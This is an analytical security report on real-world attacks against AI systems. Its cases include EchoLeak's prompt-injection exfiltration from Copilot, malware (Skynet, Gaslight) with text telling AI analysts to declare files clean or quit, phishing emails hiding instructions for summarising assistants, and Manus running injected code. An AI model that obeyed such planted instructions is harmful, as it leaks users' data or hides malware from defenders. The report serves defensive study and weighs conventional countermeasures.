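Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Labs demonstrated that an outsider could steal some of that material by sending an employee a single email (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*). When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email and follow its instructions to put sensitive information into the web address of an image. The program that displayed the answer then tried to load the image, which sent the information to the attacker. "Zero-click" means that the employee didn't have to open a link.

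The attack had to get past four observers:

- Microsoft's prompt filter looked for instructions to an AI. The email never mentioned one and read like a request to the employee.
- An output filter removed links to outside sites. It recognised the usual way of writing a link, but not a less common one that the display program also accepted.
- The browser loaded images only from approved addresses. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch a page from anywhere on request, so the attacker sent the data through it.
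- The employee might have wondered about the source of the answer. The email asked, supposedly for compliance reasons, that nobody refer to it.

An employee who opened the email could have read every word. The attack required no invisible text because the attacker hid only its purpose, as in living off the land.

The attacker also needed Copilot to retrieve the email. Aim Labs considered using copies of the text with characters altered to match many different questions, but it didn't know which retrieval model Copilot used. Instead, it wrote one long email with sections on several routine office subjects, and Copilot retrieved it.

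Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, it was fully fixed in May and publicly disclosed on 11 June. Customers didn't have to do anything. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. The product was in use at thousands of companies, but Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the attack against them.

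Each step has a counterpart in conventional attacks. The output filter failed because of a parser differential, and sending data through a trusted service is a standard way to get around address blocklists. Ravia compares the whole attack to one in which a program with few privileges gets a more privileged program to act for it. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, reports having already seen a dozen products leak data through links in a similar way, although those attacks required the victim to click.

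### Malware that addresses an AI analyst

Security staff increasingly use language models to read the code in suspicious files and explain what it does. In June 2025 someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a Windows program, which its author had named Skynet, to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus products. The program contained a passage telling any AI that read it to forget its instructions and report that it had found no malware.

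Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports that researchers noticed the passage and tested it on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1. Both ignored it and continued their analysis. The test was small, but the result is unsurprising because the passage was a crude version of the best-known phrase in prompt injection.

It's unclear whether a criminal wrote Skynet. The program looked for private keys and set up an anonymous network connection, but it printed the collected data to the screen instead of sending it anywhere. Check Point Research thought it might be a prototype and could only guess at the author's motive.

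The passage in Skynet has been compared to sandbox evasion, and Skynet also contained six ordinary checks for virtual machines. But a program that detects a sandbox stops its malicious behaviour, whereas the passage leaves that behaviour visible and is meant to make the observer misreport it.

A more serious example, a real attacker's tool, appeared a year later. *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), from SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, analyses Mac malware that steals passwords and browser data and gives its operator remote control of the computer. SentinelLABS attributes the malware with high confidence to a group aligned with North Korea.

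The malware contains 38 fake system messages about expired sessions, a full disk, a lack of memory and repeated failures, all meant for an AI analyst. Their format imitates the way analysis software separates its own instructions from the file under study. The attacker wanted the model to conclude that its tools had broken and abandon the job, whereas Skynet's author asked for a false verdict. An abandoned analysis would keep the malware's functions hidden for longer, and someone might easily mistake the failure for an ordinary fault.

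SentinelLABS discovered Gaslight after an early June update to Apple's built-in malware protection blocked one exact file. The block led SentinelLABS to a copy that someone had uploaded to VirusTotal in May. As late as 23 June, none of the VirusTotal engines that scan files without running them detected it. The fake messages can't explain this, because signatures and most classifiers don't follow instructions.

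SentinelLABS examined the program without running it and didn't test the messages on a model, so nobody has shown that they work. At least two other pieces of malware, Hades and Shai-Hulud, contained text meant to disrupt AI analysis, but each used a single block.

The most similar conventional method is crashing a network monitor that fails open, as Ptacek and Newsham described. The attacker succeeds if the analysis service treats a file it didn't finish analyzing as harmless. But if the service sends every such file to a person, the messages draw attention to the malware, because a person would easily notice 38 of them.

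### Three cases in which nobody deceived a model

Some attacks on or through AI systems don't involve misleading a model. In 2025 a publisher with no connection to the mail service Postmark released a tool that let AI agents send email through Postmark. The first fifteen versions did what users expected. The next added a line of code that sent the publisher a blind copy of every message. This hid the theft from users and from anyone who had reviewed an earlier version. The security company Koi found the change that September.

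The conventional counterpart to this attack is a malicious update to a browser extension. The agent wrote and sent each email correctly, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would have leaked the messages. AI gave people a reason to install the tool and produced a steady flow of emails that no person sent by hand.

The SesameOp malware used an AI service to hide its communications rather than attacking an AI system. Microsoft's incident responders found it in July 2025 while investigating an intrusion, and described it that November. To avoid notice by the victim's network staff, the intruders left encrypted commands for the computers they controlled in an account with OpenAI's Assistants service. The malware collected the commands and returned the results through the same service. To someone monitoring the network, this looked like a company program using a popular AI service.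 OpenAI disabled the account after Microsoft reported it.

Malware has used web mail, social networks and file-sharing sites in the same way, and Gaslight receives its commands through the messaging app Telegram. No model had to read or obey the intruders' messages. MITRE describes the Command and Control tactic in ATLAS as communication with compromised AI systems, but SesameOp controlled ordinary computers.

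The third case is an attempt to copy a model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. It put the total at more than 16 million exchanges, an average of roughly 670 per account. Many individual requests looked ordinary, and the accounts hid the connection between them from Anthropic. Some of the traffic was also mixed with unrelated requests from other customers.

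Anthropic linked the accounts through their network addresses, payment and technical details, and information from other companies. It accused the companies behind them of violating its terms, but no court has ruled on the accusation, so "criminal" may be the wrong word. If Anthropic is right, though, these companies were not researchers testing a defence. The method is a version of low-and-slow password guessing.

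### Phishing with a second reader

Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (October 2026) describes a phishing campaign that the mail-security company Barracuda analysed. The campaign targeted both employees and the AI assistants that summarised their mail. Each email had a password-protected attachment, which a mail scanner can't easily open, and gave the password in the message. It also contained hidden instructions that could make an assistant describe the email as urgent or legitimate to an employee who had overlooked the message.

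The attackers hid the attachment's contents from the scanner and the instruction from the employee. The sample also appeared to come from the recipient's own mailbox, and a public-sector domain helped it pass checks on the sender's reputation. Putting malware in a locked archive is an old phishing method. The new risk is that a program the employee trusts may describe the message as safe. Training employees to spot suspicious emails helps less if they have already read a reassuring summary.

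Barracuda found the campaign but did not say how large it was or whether any assistant had followed the hidden text. The attachment could have worked without that text, so even a report of stolen passwords would not have shown that the text contributed.

Two other reports from 2026 are less detailed. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, a company called Forever Security found a file on a customer's computer that contained instructions for a programming agent, disguised as engineering notes. The company says it stopped the attack before any serious damage but couldn't determine how the file had got there.

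### What one case can establish

A single case can show that a method works outside the laboratory. Skylight's demonstration showed that an attack known mainly from research on spam could work against a commercial detector, and the remaining question was how often it worked. A case also includes obstacles that experiments leave out. EchoLeak had to get past a prompt filter, an output filter and a browser rule in the same attempt, while most experiments test one defence at a time.

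The evidence from Skynet, Gaslight and Barracuda's emails is weaker. These cases show that someone thought the method worth trying. Adding a paragraph of text takes almost no effort, so its presence is weak evidence that the attacker had tested it.

Even a large number of incident reports can't show how common attacks are, because nobody knows how many attacks went unreported or how many harmless files and emails investigators looked through. Companies also choose what to publish. Barracuda, Check Point and SentinelOne sell protection against the attacks they describe, while Cylance and Proofpoint had reason to make the flaws in their products look small. The gap between 50% and about 85% for the same attack on Cylance gives some idea of how much this could matter, although the two companies may have tested different files.

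Unnoticed attacks are a harder problem, because a hidden attack is reported only if the hiding eventually fails. In the cases above, it often failed for reasons unrelated to the method of hiding. Apple blocked one exact Gaslight file, and someone happened to upload Skynet to a public website. A similar program that nobody uploaded would be missing from the record, and it might be better hidden than Skynet.

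Microsoft's finding that nobody exploited EchoLeak has a related weakness, because the attack left little for a customer to notice and the flaw existed for at least four months. The finding is still more credible than a customer's would be, since Microsoft runs Copilot and could search its records.

### The case against the "real-world" cases

Raff and colleagues took most of their eight cases from ATLAS and added some well-known examples from research. They list six reasons why such a case may be weak evidence of the risk to an ordinary company. Three apply to work by academics, who used only prepared data, attacked a real product without malice, or reported a flaw that no criminal is known to have used. The other three are that the attacker had an easier way to reach the same goal, that the attack wouldn't achieve what a real attacker wants, and that defences outside machine learning would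 largely prevent it.

They class the Cylance case as a reported flaw. It is one of the few cases where they think a more robust model was necessary, because anyone could buy the product and study it. They recommend no remedy for Proofpoint, since the other parts of the filter still worked. They dismiss a hat with a printed pattern that confuses face recognition, partly because a person wearing one would attract attention. This is another example of the problem of two observers, because a guard could notice the hat even if it fooled the software.

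Only one of the eight is clearly a crime. Attackers in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a government tax office's face check, then issued false invoices worth $77 million. They hid their identities from the face-recognition system, a form of impersonation. Raff and colleagues think that registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key would have prevented most of it.

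They also expect attackers to pack malware, because packing a file is easier than calculating changes that will fool a classifier. On this view, many of the attacks in research papers would work but aren't worth an attacker's time.

In their review, Raff and colleagues left out attacks that people carried out entirely by hand, such as Twitter users teaching Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages. That makes sense in a study of automated attacks. But most prompt injections are sentences that a person wrote, so a review with the same rule today would exclude much of what attackers do.

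### How far later cases answer it

The table applies the review's main objections to the cases since 2023. The last column gives a measure that doesn't involve a more robust model.

| Case | Who did it | Did the hiding work? | An ordinary measure that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Researchers | Yes, in their tests | Block every route by which an answer can load outside images |
| Skynet | Unknown | Not on the two models tested | Never rely on a model alone for the verdict |
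| Email tool | A dishonest publisher | Yes, until Koi noticed the change | Review each update before installing it |
| SesameOp | Intruders | Yes, for a time | Restrict which programs can contact outside services |
| Copying of Claude | Rival companies, according to Anthropic | Yes, for many exchanges | Check who customers are and link related accounts |
| Gaslight | A group aligned with North Korea | Unknown | Send unfinished analyses to a person |
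| Phishing with hidden text | Criminals | Unknown | Remove hidden text and confirm payment changes separately |

Attacks on AI systems no longer come only from researchers. Real attackers were behind at least four of the seven incidents, and behind five if Anthropic is right. Researchers still stage some. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how Salt Labs sent an encoded instruction to Manus, an AI agent that can read a user's mail. Manus decoded the text and ran the code before warning its user. Manus's developer has since fixed the flaw.

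The claim that such attacks wouldn't help a real attacker has also become harder to defend, most clearly for attacks that copy models. Raff and colleagues considered copying unrealistic because a thief could more easily build a model, and the copy would never be better than the original. They calculated that copying a translation service with over 100 languages would require repeating the attack more than 5,000 times. If Anthropic's account is correct, three companies decided that 16 million exchanges were worth the effort. Answers in a few valuable areas, such as programming, could improve a model they already had, so they didn't need a complete copy.

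It is less clear whether real attackers have succeeded with hidden instructions. The two cases with the best evidence of success, the email tool and SesameOp, are conventional attacks in which no model was deceived. In Gaslight and the phishing campaign, real attackers tried to mislead a model, but nobody has shown that they succeeded. EchoLeak shows that such an attack could succeed against a major product, but no real attacker was involved.

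The later cases mostly support the third objection, that ordinary security would reduce the risk. Every row of the table has a plausible ordinary security measure. Some of these measures have drawbacks. An assistant that ignores all outside email is less useful, and people who review every update may stop reading carefully.

Raff and colleagues do not argue that robust models are never worth having. They recommend them for governments, banks, and companies whose models end up in other companies' products, and give a simple way to estimate the break-even point. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the ordinary model, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, and $z$ the accuracy that a robust model gives up. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust one is wrong about attacks only as often as about other inputs. If all errors cost the same and training costs nothing extra,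 the robust model is worth having when

$$z < pA.$$

If accuracy is 95% and 1% of inputs are attacks, the company should give up no more than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. In the experiment by Nasr and colleagues, adversarial training lowered the accuracy of Gmail's file-type detector by about two points, so by this rule it would be worthwhile only if more than 2% of files were attacks.

A successful attack usually costs more than an ordinary mistake, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. If it costs $k$ times as much, their equation gives

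$$z < \frac{kpA}{1-p+kp}.$$

With $k = 100$ and the same 1% of attacks, the acceptable loss rises to about 48 points, so almost any robust model would be worthwhile. If $k$ stays at 100 but only one input in 10,000 is an attack, the acceptable loss falls back to just under one point. The decision therefore depends heavily on $p$, which can't be obtained from incident reports. Raff and colleagues suggest that a company estimate it by having people carefully check a random sample of the model's decisions.

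Even a large sample may contain no examples of a very rare attack. Nakibly and Babo found about 0.3 attacks per million items on GitHub. At that rate, a defence that lowers accuracy by one percentage point would be worthwhile only if a successful attack did around 35,000 times as much harm as an ordinary error. That ratio may be realistic for an agent that holds a company's access keys, if its ordinary errors are mislabelled bug reports.
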